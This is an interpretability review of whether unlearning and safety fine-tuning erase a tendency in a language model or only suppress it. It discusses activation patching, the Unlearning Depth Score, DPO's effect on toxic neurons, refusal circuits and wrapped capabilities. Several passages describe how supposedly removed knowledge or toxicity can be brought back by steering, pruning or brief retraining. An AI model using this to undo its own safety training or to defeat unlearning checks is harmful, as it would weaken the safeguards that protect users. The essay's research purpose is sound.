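The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens. If restoring a component cuts the error from 10 to 2, the recovery score is 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the activations of the last two or three MLPs raised the score to at least 0.8. Restoring attention outputs also helped, but mostly because it changed later MLP activations. When Hong and colleagues held the other components at their unlearned values, restoring attention outputs scored only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the activations of the last three MLPs still reached 0.8.

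In that experiment, the unlearned model's own value vectors produced nearly the original output when given the original activations. Unlearning had therefore left those vectors largely intact, as in the toy model when a tendency is bypassed. But the activations came from a run of the original model, which had already computed the answer, and the experiment inserted them just before the output. So it shows that the last layers can still write the answer when they receive the right activations, but not that the unlearned model still computes it. It also leaves open whether unlearning changed the stream that reaches those neurons or their keys, and a changed key would count as overwriting.

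Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into a stronger version of this problem with image classifiers. They used sparse autoencoders to find features specific to a forgotten class, and moved those features in the unlearned network towards their original values:

new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

A multiplier of 1 would copy the original value. With a multiplier of 10, a feature that had dropped from 1 to 0 comes back as 10. For a network that had unlearned birds by training on random labels, this raised accuracy on birds from 0% to 100% at each of the three layers tested. Jang and colleagues conclude that most of their 12 unlearning methods only suppress. But as a control, they also retrained a pretrained network without any bird pictures, and steering raised its accuracy from 0% to between 96% and 100%. They attribute this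 to features learned in pretraining, which may be right, but the amplified features may also supply much of the answer themselves. Either way, because the test restores the control almost perfectly, it cannot show that an unlearning method failed.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the opposite direction. They paste activations from the unlearned model into the original one, which can still turn them into an answer. If the original model still gives the right answer, the pasted activations must have kept most of what it needs. The patch cannot bring in the original model's knowledge, because it comes from the unlearned model. The resulting Unlearning Depth Score runs from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (as absent as in a reference model that was never taught it).

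The procedure has two stages. Take a statement that an invented author "predominantly writes in the genre of historical fiction". Lee, Kim and Jo feed the whole sentence to each model and look only at the positions where the model predicts the tokens of "historical fiction". In the first stage, they save the never-taught model's residual stream at those positions in layer l, paste it into the original model, and record how much the log-probability of the answer falls, averaged over its tokens:

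D₁(l) = log-probability in the original model − log-probability after pasting from the never-taught model

A large D₁ means that the original model has something at that layer that the never-taught model lacks. The analysis includes only layers where D₁ is above 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the probability of each answer token. Early layers often miss this threshold, presumably because the original model can look the fact up again after the patch, using the author's name earlier in the sentence, which the patch doesn't change.

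The second stage repeats the procedure with the unlearned model as the source, which gives D₂(l). The ratio for each layer is

r(l) = D₂(l) / D₁(l), clipped to between 0 and 1

and the score is the average of these ratios, weighted by D₁:

score = Σ D₁(l) · r(l) / Σ D₁(l)

Suppose that two layers pass the threshold, with first-stage drops of 4 and 2 and second-stage drops of 1 and 2. The ratios are 1/4 = 0.25 and 2/2 = 1, and the score is

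(4 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / (4 + 2) = 3/6 = 0.5

A plain average of the ratios would be 0.625. The weighting counts the first layer twice as much because the never-taught model fell short of the original by twice as much there. A model's overall score is its average over all questions.

To check the scale, Lee, Kim and Jo scored models with about one billion parameters that were trained without part of the forgotten material. A model trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and one trained without half of it scored 0.496. They also scored 30 models trained with the material and 30 trained without it. For a random pair with one model from each group, the score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a version based on the logit lens. A cut-off of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

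They then applied eight unlearning methods to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on the same benchmark of invented authors. These are the scores for each method at the settings that looked best on measures of output:

| Method | What the training does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | lowers the right answer's logit in a frozen copy and trains the model to match | 0.871 |
| AltPO | prefers plausible wrong answers to the right one | 0.816 |
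| SimNPO | makes the right answer less likely, adjusting for length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | prefers "I don't know" to the right answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | pushes a layer's activations towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | makes the right answer less likely relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | raises the error on forgotten answers and lowers it on others | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | trains on "I don't know" as the answer | 0.251 |

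Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the cut-off of 0.77. IdkNLL and IdkDPO both teach the model to say "I don't know". IdkNLL does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which leaves most of the answer in place. IdkDPO also penalises the old answer, and the knowledge is much harder to recover afterwards. In one IdkNLL model, the score was 0.624 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and everything else. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" but has no particular relation to a person's name, so training on it changes little about how the model represents the name.

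Patching can also detect information that decoding misses. For the "historical fiction" example in an IdkDPO model, the logit-lens score was 0.801 and indicated that the answer was completely erased in layers 7 to 13, but the patching score was only 0.209. Unlearning had apparently moved the information into directions that the unembedding could not decode but the original model's later layers could still use. So failing to decode information doesn't prove it was erased either, and brief further training sometimes restores material that probes had missed.

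The score can't always distinguish garbled activations from erased ones, because clipping turns any drop larger than the never-taught model's into a 1. UNDIAL may be an example. It has the highest score in the table, but it is very far from the never-taught model on tests of whether its outputs reveal what it was trained on. The results come from a single benchmark of short facts about fictional people, which the models had learned in fine-tuning. A tendency learned throughout pretraining could behave differently.

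To use the method on insults, a researcher would insert the polite model's activations into the base model and measure how much the probability of the obscenity falls. The first stage requires a never-taught model, which usually doesn't exist. Lee, Kim and Jo found that the second stage alone ranked their 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. A researcher could therefore still tell which of two tuned models had kept more of the tendency, but not whether either had lost it.

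### Whether the tuned model uses what is left

The Unlearning Depth Score can show that the original model is able to use the unlearned model's activations, but it doesn't test whether the unlearned model uses them itself. If fine-tuning has overwritten the later layers that turned a feature into an insult, the activations could pass this test perfectly and still have no effect in the model that produced them.

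Some indirect evidence comes from removing the hidden information and testing how well the model relearns. Reisizadeh and colleagues' unlearning method, PARS, trains the model so that decoders at several layers recover less of this information. They then briefly retrained the unlearned models on part of the forgotten news articles. Verbatim recall rose to 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist this kind of relearning. The PARS score is about 35% lower, although the paper's text gives the figure as 61%. On the invented authors, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4. The information the decoders read may therefore help a model relearn, but the evidence is mixed, and PARS also changes the weights in other ways.

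A more direct test is to silence the feature inside the tuned model. In the toy model, the margin in favour of the obscenity is −1 after fine-tuning. If a later component always subtracts 4, setting the neuron's activation to 0 lowers the margin to 0 − 4 − 1 = −5, and the obscenity's probability falls from 0.27 to less than 0.01. The same happens if a rival has outcompeted the insult. If fine-tuning has erased the neuron's value vector, silencing the neuron changes nothing, because it already contributed nothing. A drop therefore shows that the neuron still pushes the tuned model towards the insult, which no probe can establish.

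The result is harder to interpret if the margin doesn't drop. If the inhibitor subtracts 2 for every unit of the neuron's activation, silencing the neuron also switches off the inhibitor, and the margin stays at −1, as it does in the overwritten model. A researcher who knows where the inhibitor is can separate these cases with path patching, by silencing the neuron while holding the inhibitor's output at −4, which lowers the margin to −5 again.

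## Is something holding the tendency down?

The path-patching test only works if the researcher already knows where the inhibitor is, meaning the part of the network that works against the producer. Finding the inhibitor is a second way to show suppression, in addition to checking that the producer still fires.

### What an inhibitor has to do

A component must meet three conditions to count as an inhibitor. Its output must counteract the producer's, which in the insult example means lowering the obscenity's score. It must be active on the prompts where the tendency would otherwise show, since a component active only on recipes can't explain why a model has stopped swearing. And removing it must bring the tendency back, but only if the producer is intact. An inhibitor can be as simple as a fixed negative weight and need not resemble a motive.

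In the inhibited toy model, the producer adds 4 to the obscenity's score, the inhibitor subtracts 4, and the polite alternative has a score of 1. To test the third condition, the researcher measures the obscenity's probability four times: with both parts in place, with only the producer removed, with only the inhibitor removed, and with both removed.

| | Producer intact | Producer removed |
|---|---|---|
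| Inhibitor intact | 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, probability 0.27 | 0 − 4 − 1 = −5, probability 0.007 |
| Inhibitor removed | 4 − 1 = +3, probability 0.95 | 0 − 1 = −1, probability 0.27 |

The bottom-right cell guards against a false positive. If removing a supposed inhibitor brings an insult back, the intervention may have released the producer, or it may have pushed the model directly towards the insult, as the amplified bird features may have done in Jang and colleagues' control network. If the insult still returns when the producer is removed as well, it came from somewhere else.

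With an inhibitor that grows with the producer's activation, only the top-right cell changes, to 0.27.

A strengthened rival gives the same four numbers as the constant inhibitor. If fine-tuning raised the polite word's score from 1 to 5, undoing that change also raises the obscenity's probability from 0.27 to 0.95. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to compare the obscenity's score with those of the rest of the vocabulary. An inhibitor lowers the obscenity's score relative to every other word, while a strengthened rival lowers it relative to the polite word only.

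### Toxicity after DPO

Two studies of toxicity show how hard it can be to find a component that is holding a tendency down. Lee and colleagues built 24,576 training pairs by having GPT-2 medium continue Wikipedia sentences twice, once as normal and once while their toxicity probe steered it towards abuse. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the model's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208, scored by an automated rater on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extreme toxicity.

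DPO barely changed the model's weights. All of them, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their base-model counterparts. But those neurons fired less strongly, because DPO had shifted the residual stream that reaches them so that it pointed less towards their keys.

The shift was the sum of thousands of small contributions from neurons in earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the stream, but negative activations reversed their effect. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has an activation slightly below zero. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector moves by one unit in some direction, the neuron's output moves by 0.1 units in the opposite direction.

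This is a bypass, as we use the term, and it doesn't require a later component to cancel the producer's output. Lee and colleagues also returned the model to its original level of toxicity, as we would expect if the producer had survived.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* tests how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons. The experiment takes a base model and sets the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO, leaving everything else unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this should reproduce most of its effect. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different rater than Lee and colleagues' figures, so the two aren't comparable.

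| Model tested | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Tuned with DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Base model with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Base model with neurons that push less towards toxicity patched | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| The same, plus neurons that push harder against it | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

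In GPT-2 medium, DPO lowers the toxicity score by 0.335, and the toxic neurons alone account for 0.080 of that drop, or 24%. Their share is 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Under a stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if its value vector projects to toxic words, the shares fall to between 0.4% and 20%.

The last two rows of the table combine four groups of neurons. The study sorts neurons by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. It keeps only those whose contribution to toxicity fell, 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. Toxic value vectors with positive activations and anti-toxic ones with negative activations pushed towards toxicity before DPO and now push less. The other two groups already pushed against toxicity and now push harder.

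The first pair resembles a bypass and the second resembles inhibition, and their relative contributions vary widely between models. Patching the first pair reproduces about 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, a little over 60% in Gemma and Mistral, and only 12% in Llama. Adding the second pair brings Llama to 85%, Gemma to 94%, and GPT-2 medium and Mistral past 100%. The split is approximate because the groups interact and the study patched them in one fixed order. Still, Lee and colleagues' bypass account seems to fit GPT-2 medium, the small model they studied, much better than Llama.

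In two models, patching reduces toxicity more than DPO does, probably because it leaves out all the neurons that DPO made more toxic. A more serious worry is that the patches insert average activations, which erases whatever those neurons were computing about the particular prompt. That alone might make text blander. But the same kind of patch, applied to the neurons that DPO made more toxic, made the text more toxic, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

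A second experiment needed no activations from the DPO model. It changed the activations of 55% of the base model's neurons by 1% each, lowering them for neurons that point towards toxicity and raising them for the rest. Toxicity fell to DPO's level or below in all four models. Small changes across the network are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much, though DPO may not work in quite the same way.

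This makes a single inhibitor unlikely. In Llama, the patched groups contain 239,460 neurons, many of which oppose toxicity slightly more than before. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, but removing them all would disable a large part of the network. The two-by-two test also requires the part that produces toxicity to be separable from the part that opposes it, and here the two may share neurons.

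*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* concludes that the harmful capabilities are only thinly masked and that a small disruption anywhere in the network could bring them back. The nearly unchanged value vectors support the first claim, but the second doesn't follow from the opposition being spread across many neurons. Damaging a few hundred of the 239,460 neurons would remove only a few hundred tiny pushes against those capabilities, so spreading the opposition could just as well make it sturdier.

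### The alignment veto

Refusals look like a better place to find a compact inhibitor, because one kind of response replaces many different answers. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, they took the scores of the answer options at the first position of its reply and rescaled them into a distribution. On 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as domestic violence and gender equality, these distributions matched the real survey slightly better than the answers the models gave when they did not refuse (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match).

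Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, meaning safety training blocks an accurate answer the model has already formed. The effect is small and narrow. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average match disappeared, though the full distributions for refused questions were still somewhat closer to the survey.

The measurement also can't show whether anything inhibits the answers. Suppose "yes" and "no" have scores of 3 and 1. Fine-tuning could lower both scores by 4, which would be inhibition, or raise the score of a refusal's opening word by 4, in which case the refusal would have outcompeted the answers. Both changes reduce the odds of "yes" and "no" against the refusal by the same factor, and neither changes the rescaled distribution over "yes" and "no".

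To look for the mechanism, Zahraei and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a middle layer of Tulu-3-8B, an openly available tuned model. One autoencoder had a feature that fired on 28.6% of the sensitive questions, on under 0.4% of the moderately sensitive ones, and on none of the benign ones. They repeated the training from 30 random starting points and each time removed the feature that best picked out sensitive questions. The answer predicted at that layer rose by 0.29 points on average, but it rose in only 16 of the 30 runs. For the version of Tulu saved right after DPO, it rose in 19 of 30.

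Each autoencoder had 8,192 features to learn from at most 1,000 activation vectors, so this instability isn't surprising. Removing the feature never changed the prediction for benign questions, but the feature doesn't fire on those questions, so removing it could have no effect. More importantly, the experiment measured which answer the layer predicted, not whether the model then refused. The feature is active in the right place, but the experiment doesn't show that removing it makes the model answer instead of refusing.

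Zahraei and colleagues also infer that DPO installed the feature, since its effect is as strong right after DPO as at the end of training. To show that, they would need to compare it with the model before DPO. They found no clear equivalent in OLMo or Llama, where the best candidates barely distinguished sensitive questions from the rest and removing them had no reliable effect.

Control of refusal through a direction in the residual stream did carry over. Moving Llama's activations along this direction changed the share of refusals in its generated text from 0% at one end to 100% at the other. The unmodified model refused 3 of the 20 test items, so the intervention added most of the refusals in that range, and the evidence of release comes from only three items. In a separate test, removing the refusal direction from Llama eliminated no more refusals than removing random directions. In Tulu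 it did somewhat better at one layer, where it eliminated every refusal while random directions eliminated 88%.

Activation patching gave a clearer result in Tulu. Zahraei and colleagues found pairs of countries where the model answered a question about one country but refused the same question about the other. Pasting one layer's activations from the answered prompt into the refused one turned the refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Pasting in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7 of 48. The activations at that layer therefore seem to contain something that refusal depends on, but usually not enough to cause a refusal by themselves. The 48 pairs came from only eight questions, and there were too few suitable pairs to repeat the test in Llama.

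### A default that recognition switches off

A clearer example of inhibition comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continues with "Pickleball". Nobody famous has that name, and pretraining would encourage a guess. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, the model replies that it is sorry but can't find a record of him.

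*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the difference with a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. Researchers can then graph which features raise or lower which others on a particular prompt. In the chat version of the Batkin prompt, features related to sports push the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them and pushes it towards an apology. Features that fire on nearly any chat prompt activate this group, so it seems to be on by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

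When asked about Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, the model answers "Basketball". Features that respond to familiar people and known answers reduce the activity of the "can't answer" features. The suppressed tendency here is declining to answer, which the "can't answer" features produce and the "known answer" features inhibit. The guess about Batkin is different, because the graph shows a stronger competing response outweighing it, not a component cancelling it.

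Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest doubt about the answer. When they activated those features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. So removing the inhibitor partly releases the tendency to decline, and adding it where it was missing stops the model from declining. In the two-by-two test, suppressing both groups on the Jordan prompt should give "Basketball" again, because nothing would be left to produce the doubt.

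The same circuit may explain a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name is familiar, and they held down the "can't answer" group even though the model couldn't answer correctly. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model refuse.

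Contrary to prediction, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. Because they studied a tuned model, the experiment doesn't show which of these connections fine-tuning created.

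### When ablation misleads

Tests for an inhibitor remove components, but the rest of the network often compensates and hides the effect, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers and found that another layer would compensate. They also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of whichever token is most likely.

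For an attention head, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head's own output adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2. Other parts of the network have then compensated for the remaining 0.3.

One cause is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of what an early one adds, much like the proportional inhibitor in the toy model. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the later component cancels 70%, so ablating the early one lowers the score by only 30% of what it added. In one small model they studied, the erasing neurons varied so much that none was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An inhibitor found on one prompt may therefore do nothing on another.

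Another cause is the network's final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger, even with no opposing component involved. If this scales up the remaining scores by 2%, a token with a score of 15 gains 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair. Replacing a component with zeros distorts the size most, which is a reason to use averages or activations from other texts instead.

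Self-repair can also hide an inhibitor. Suppose removing the toy model's inhibitor activates a backup that subtracts 3. The margin then rises from −1 to 0 instead of +3, and the obscenity's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.5. The tendency would look half overwritten, even though the component that produces it is unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to look for such backups by removing the main components and then measuring which of the remaining ones have become important.

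Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that most of these components are backups. They asked four tuned models whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the verdict, and the researchers varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. If λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for its reverse, a later component's contribution to the verdict roughly follows a straight line:

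E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes −2 in normal operation and +1 when the signal is gone. The straight line suggests that the component was opposing the signal all along. An ordinary ablation compares only normal operation with the signal removed, so the component appears to have started compensating for the loss. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

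Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation, and one true-or-false task can't settle whether it does. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. Their warning about ablation applies more widely, though. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Removing the signal would require an activation of 3, midway between the two. Setting it to 0 pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement, to λ = −3. Zeroing a suspected inhibitor could overshoot in the same way and push the model towards the insult.

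The counterweights respond the same way in the base versions of all four models. Ahmad and colleagues also cite a survey of 18 models in which the push against the predicted token was typically seven times as large as the push for it. A component that opposes the obscenity in a polite model may therefore have done so before fine-tuning. It can meet all three conditions for an inhibitor without explaining why the behaviour changed.

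A researcher therefore has to measure the same component in the base model and compare how strongly it opposes each unit of the producer's activity in both models. Comparing total opposition could be misleading, because the producer fires less in a bypassed model, so an unchanged component would also push back less and appear to have been weakened by fine-tuning. If the opposition per unit is the same in both models, fine-tuning has not strengthened that component's response to the producer, and the model's politeness probably has another cause.

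## Wrappers learned on tasks with known rules

To compare a component in the base and tuned models, a researcher needs to know what it did before fine-tuning. This is often the hardest thing to find out for tendencies that come from web text. Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with known rules, so they knew which capability each pretrained model had and could look for it after fine-tuning.

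In the main task, the pretrained model counts how often "a" occurs in a string, and fine-tuning trains it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurs exactly once more than "a". The model can then answer every training question correctly by counting the "a"s and adding one, without looking for "b".

These strings can't distinguish between the three possibilities Jain and colleagues list. The model would give the same answers whether it learned to transform its "a" count, replaced its "a" counter with a new one for "b", or learned to make more use of a "b" counter it already had alongside the "a" counter.

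### Adding one to the old count

Let f(x) be the number of "a"s in a string x, and let g be the transformation that fine-tuning adds. If g adds one, the tuned model computes

g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1

For "abcbab", f(x) is 2 and the model answers 3, which is the correct number of "b"s. For "bbbc", f(x) is 0 and the model answers 1, although the string has three "b"s.

Jain and colleagues call a capability strongly relevant to the new task if some function g makes g(f(x)) correct on every input the task covers. It is weakly relevant if g(f(x)) is correct on the fine-tuning examples but not on all other inputs. In their natural-language example, the task is to continue a film review in the same tone. Spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant, because they often appear in negative reviews but also in phrases like "definitely not bad". Recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant.

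When the old capability, f, was only weakly relevant, they could often find neurons or layers in the second half of the network that seemed to carry out g. They call g a wrapper and the combination g∘f a wrapped capability. The old capability has to keep running because the wrapper works on its output. The wrapper doesn't have to oppose the old capability, and might, for example, just add one to a count that f produces.

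### A compiled model and a trained one

Jain and colleagues built two kinds of model. They made the first with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their counting program became a network with three layers and one attention head per layer, and the head that does the counting attends only to "a"s. Because the researchers built the capability into the network, they know where it is.

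The second kind of model learned its capabilities from data, as a language model does. It had about 3 million parameters and six layers, and was trained on strings of 250 letters from an artificial grammar. Each string began with tokens that named a task and a letter, such as counting the "a"s among the last 40 letters. The researchers varied how often the pretraining strings named "b". If they named it often, the model could already count "b" before fine-tuning, so it had a strongly relevant capability. The researchers also varied how many fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

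The table shows the trained model's accuracy after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at the middle of three learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

| Pretraining questions about "b" | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Counts "a" | Counts "b" where the shortcut works | Counts "b" where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 10.2% | 79.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | all | 17.5% | 100% | 0% |
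| 30% | none | 97.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 30% | all | 41.2% | 100% | 19.6% |

In the second row, the model answers every question correctly where the shortcut works and none where it fails, so it has not learned to count "b". When asked to count "a" on strings where the shortcut works, it also scores 0%, as we would expect if it now adds one to every count. But it can't always be adding one, since it still counts "a" correctly on 17.5% of the other strings.

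The third row shows the opposite extreme, where a model that could already count both letters hardly got worse at counting "a" after being fine-tuned to count "b".

### Finding the wrapper

If a wrapper causes the wrong answers, removing it should bring the old count back. Jain and colleagues looked for it by pruning, which means setting chosen weights or neurons to zero. They measured the tuned model's loss L on counting "a" and worked out how the loss would respond to each weight w. To a first approximation,

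change in L from removing w ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

If a weight is 0.5 and the gradient ∂L/∂w is 0.4, removing the weight should lower the loss by about 0.2, the product of the two. They removed the weights or neurons with the largest products.

In trained models that had rarely seen questions about "b", removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and lowered accuracy on the new task. This worked only with a small learning rate during fine-tuning. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on "a" by over 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut. Jain and colleagues also checked that the pruned compiled model still gave a range of answers, because a model that always answered with the same common number could have scored well by luck.

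This is close to the test that separates suppression from overwriting in the toy model, since the researchers undo a change outside the producer and the old output returns. The search uses the correct answers for "a", so it could in principle pick neurons whose removal happens to help. Running the same search on a network that had never learned to count "a" would test for this, though deleting a handful of neurons is unlikely to create a counter where none existed.

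The probe results support the same conclusion. Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe after each of the six layers, at the position where the model gives its answer, and tested it on strings without the shortcut. The probes usually recovered the count of "a" about as well as they did in the pretrained model, and their accuracy rose and fell through the layers in a similar way. They did worse only on a model that had rarely seen questions about "b" and had been fine-tuned at the middle learning rate. The only baseline was the pretrained model, so the results lack a comparison with a model that was never taught to count.

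In the compiled model, the attention maps show the old computation directly. After fine-tuning with the shortcut, the head still attended to "a" and barely attended to "b", even though the model now gave the correct count of "b" on the training strings.

### Where fine-tuning changed the computation

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". The detailed results are less uniform and depend on the learning rate and on whether the new task can use the old capability.

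Without the shortcut, the compiled model behaved differently at each learning rate:

| Learning rate | Counts "b" correctly | What the head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 27.2% | "a" only |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | both letters |
| 0.1 | 100% | attention to "a" badly disrupted |

The old computation survived at the lowest of these rates, but the model did not learn the new task. At the highest rate, the model learned the task but lost the old computation, and further training on counting "a" did not restore the original attention pattern. When all the data contained the shortcut, the head kept attending to "a" even at high rates, presumably because the model still needed that count.

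The pruning results for trained models follow a similar pattern. Among models that had rarely seen "b" questions, those fine-tuned at the highest learning rate had a removable wrapper only if every fine-tuning string contained the shortcut. At the middle rate, only some of the strings needed to contain it. At the lowest rate, Jain and colleagues found wrappers whatever the data, but the model fine-tuned without the shortcut counted "b" correctly on only 51.8% of strings. Its old capability may have survived partly because it had only partly learned the new task.

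The learning rate had an even clearer effect on a second compiled task. The original program finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in one layer and reading off the fifth in a later layer. To find the letter at another rank, the model only has to change which position it reads. At a learning rate of 0.0001, it did this, kept the sorting step and scored 91.1% on data without a shortcut. Higher rates damaged the sorting step, and the score fell to 28.5% at 0.001 before recovering to 52.6% at 0.01 and 99.3% at 0.1. Since the model trained at 0.1 scored so well with its original sorting step disrupted, fine-tuning had probably built another way to do the task.

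### Training the model back

Jain and colleagues then trained the tuned models to count "a" again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Relearning should take few steps if the counter is still there. As a control, they took a model that had learned only to count "b" in pretraining and fine-tuned it to count "a", to see how quickly a model learns the task when it was never taught it before.

| Starting point | Steps until the model counts "a" well |
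|---|---|
| Pretraining often asked about "b" | 100 to 1,000 |
| Pretraining rarely asked about "b" | about 3,000 |
| Never taught to count "a" | about 4,500 |

The saving is large in the first row but only a third in the second, where fine-tuning is most likely to produce a wrapper. If only 5 to 15 neurons kept the model from giving its old answers, one might expect training to remove them much sooner. The number of steps somewhat understates the difference, because the tuned models could relearn at a small learning rate, while the control needed a larger one to reach perfect accuracy. In the trained models, unlike the compiled model, the count also came back after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate.

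A faster return of the ability also doesn't show that the counter survived intact, since even a damaged one could speed up training. The pruning results give independent evidence of what remained in this case, but whether revival can serve as a general test of suppression is a separate question.

### Stories without plot twists

To get closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with labels such as "dialogue", "bad ending" or "twist", and the model learns to write stories that match the labels. The researchers then tried to remove its ability to write twists.

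They used three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first left out all stories with twists. The second also put the "twist" label on stories without one, which taught the model to ignore the request. The third left out stories with twists and replaced the label "foreshadowing" with "twist". Afterwards they trained each model on stories with twists and used a classifier to check its output. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The figures are the percentages of stories in which the classifier found a twist.

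| Fine-tuning data | Learning rate | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twists | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| No twists, label on other stories | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists, label swapped | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| No twists, label on other stories | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
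| No twists, label swapped | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control, never taught twists | | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Most of these models were still writing twists. Only the ones that learned to ignore the request started at the control's level of 12%, so they are the fairest comparison. After 30 steps they reached 56% and 44%, against 31% for the control. Nearly every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each cell is based on about 16 stories. If so, the 30-step figures represent nine and seven stories with twists, against five for the control. The gap is wider at 300 steps and gone by 3,000.

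Loss on twist stories gives stronger evidence. During retraining, the tuned models reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps, a level the control never reached. Something useful for modelling twists had therefore survived, even if the small samples of generated stories are a poor measure of it.

Probes also detected twists in the tuned models almost as well as in the original at the lower learning rate, and somewhat less well at the higher one. The baseline here includes a model that never saw twists, and its probe did worse. But the probes are applied at the end of a finished story to detect whether it contained a twist, so they measure recognition of twists rather than a tendency to write them.

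### Whether the result applies to penalised tendencies

A model that takes the shortcut of finding the number of "b"s by adding one to the number of "a"s still needs to count the "a"s on every example. Any damage to that old capability raises the loss, so training repairs it. A penalty on insults doesn't protect the mechanism that produces them in this way, because the model can give a polite answer without first working out the insult. Training can therefore weaken that mechanism without making the answer worse.

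The training signal from a penalty may also fade before it removes the mechanism behind the old behaviour. The DPO loss has the form −log sigmoid(z), where z grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Its gradient with respect to z has size sigmoid(−z), which falls from 0.5 at the start, when z is 0, to about 0.018 when z is 4. The gradient is then less than a twenty-fifth of its initial size, whether or not the old mechanism is still there. A mechanism that survives a penalty would do so because the gradient shrank before training removed it, whereas a wrapped capability survives because the model uses it.

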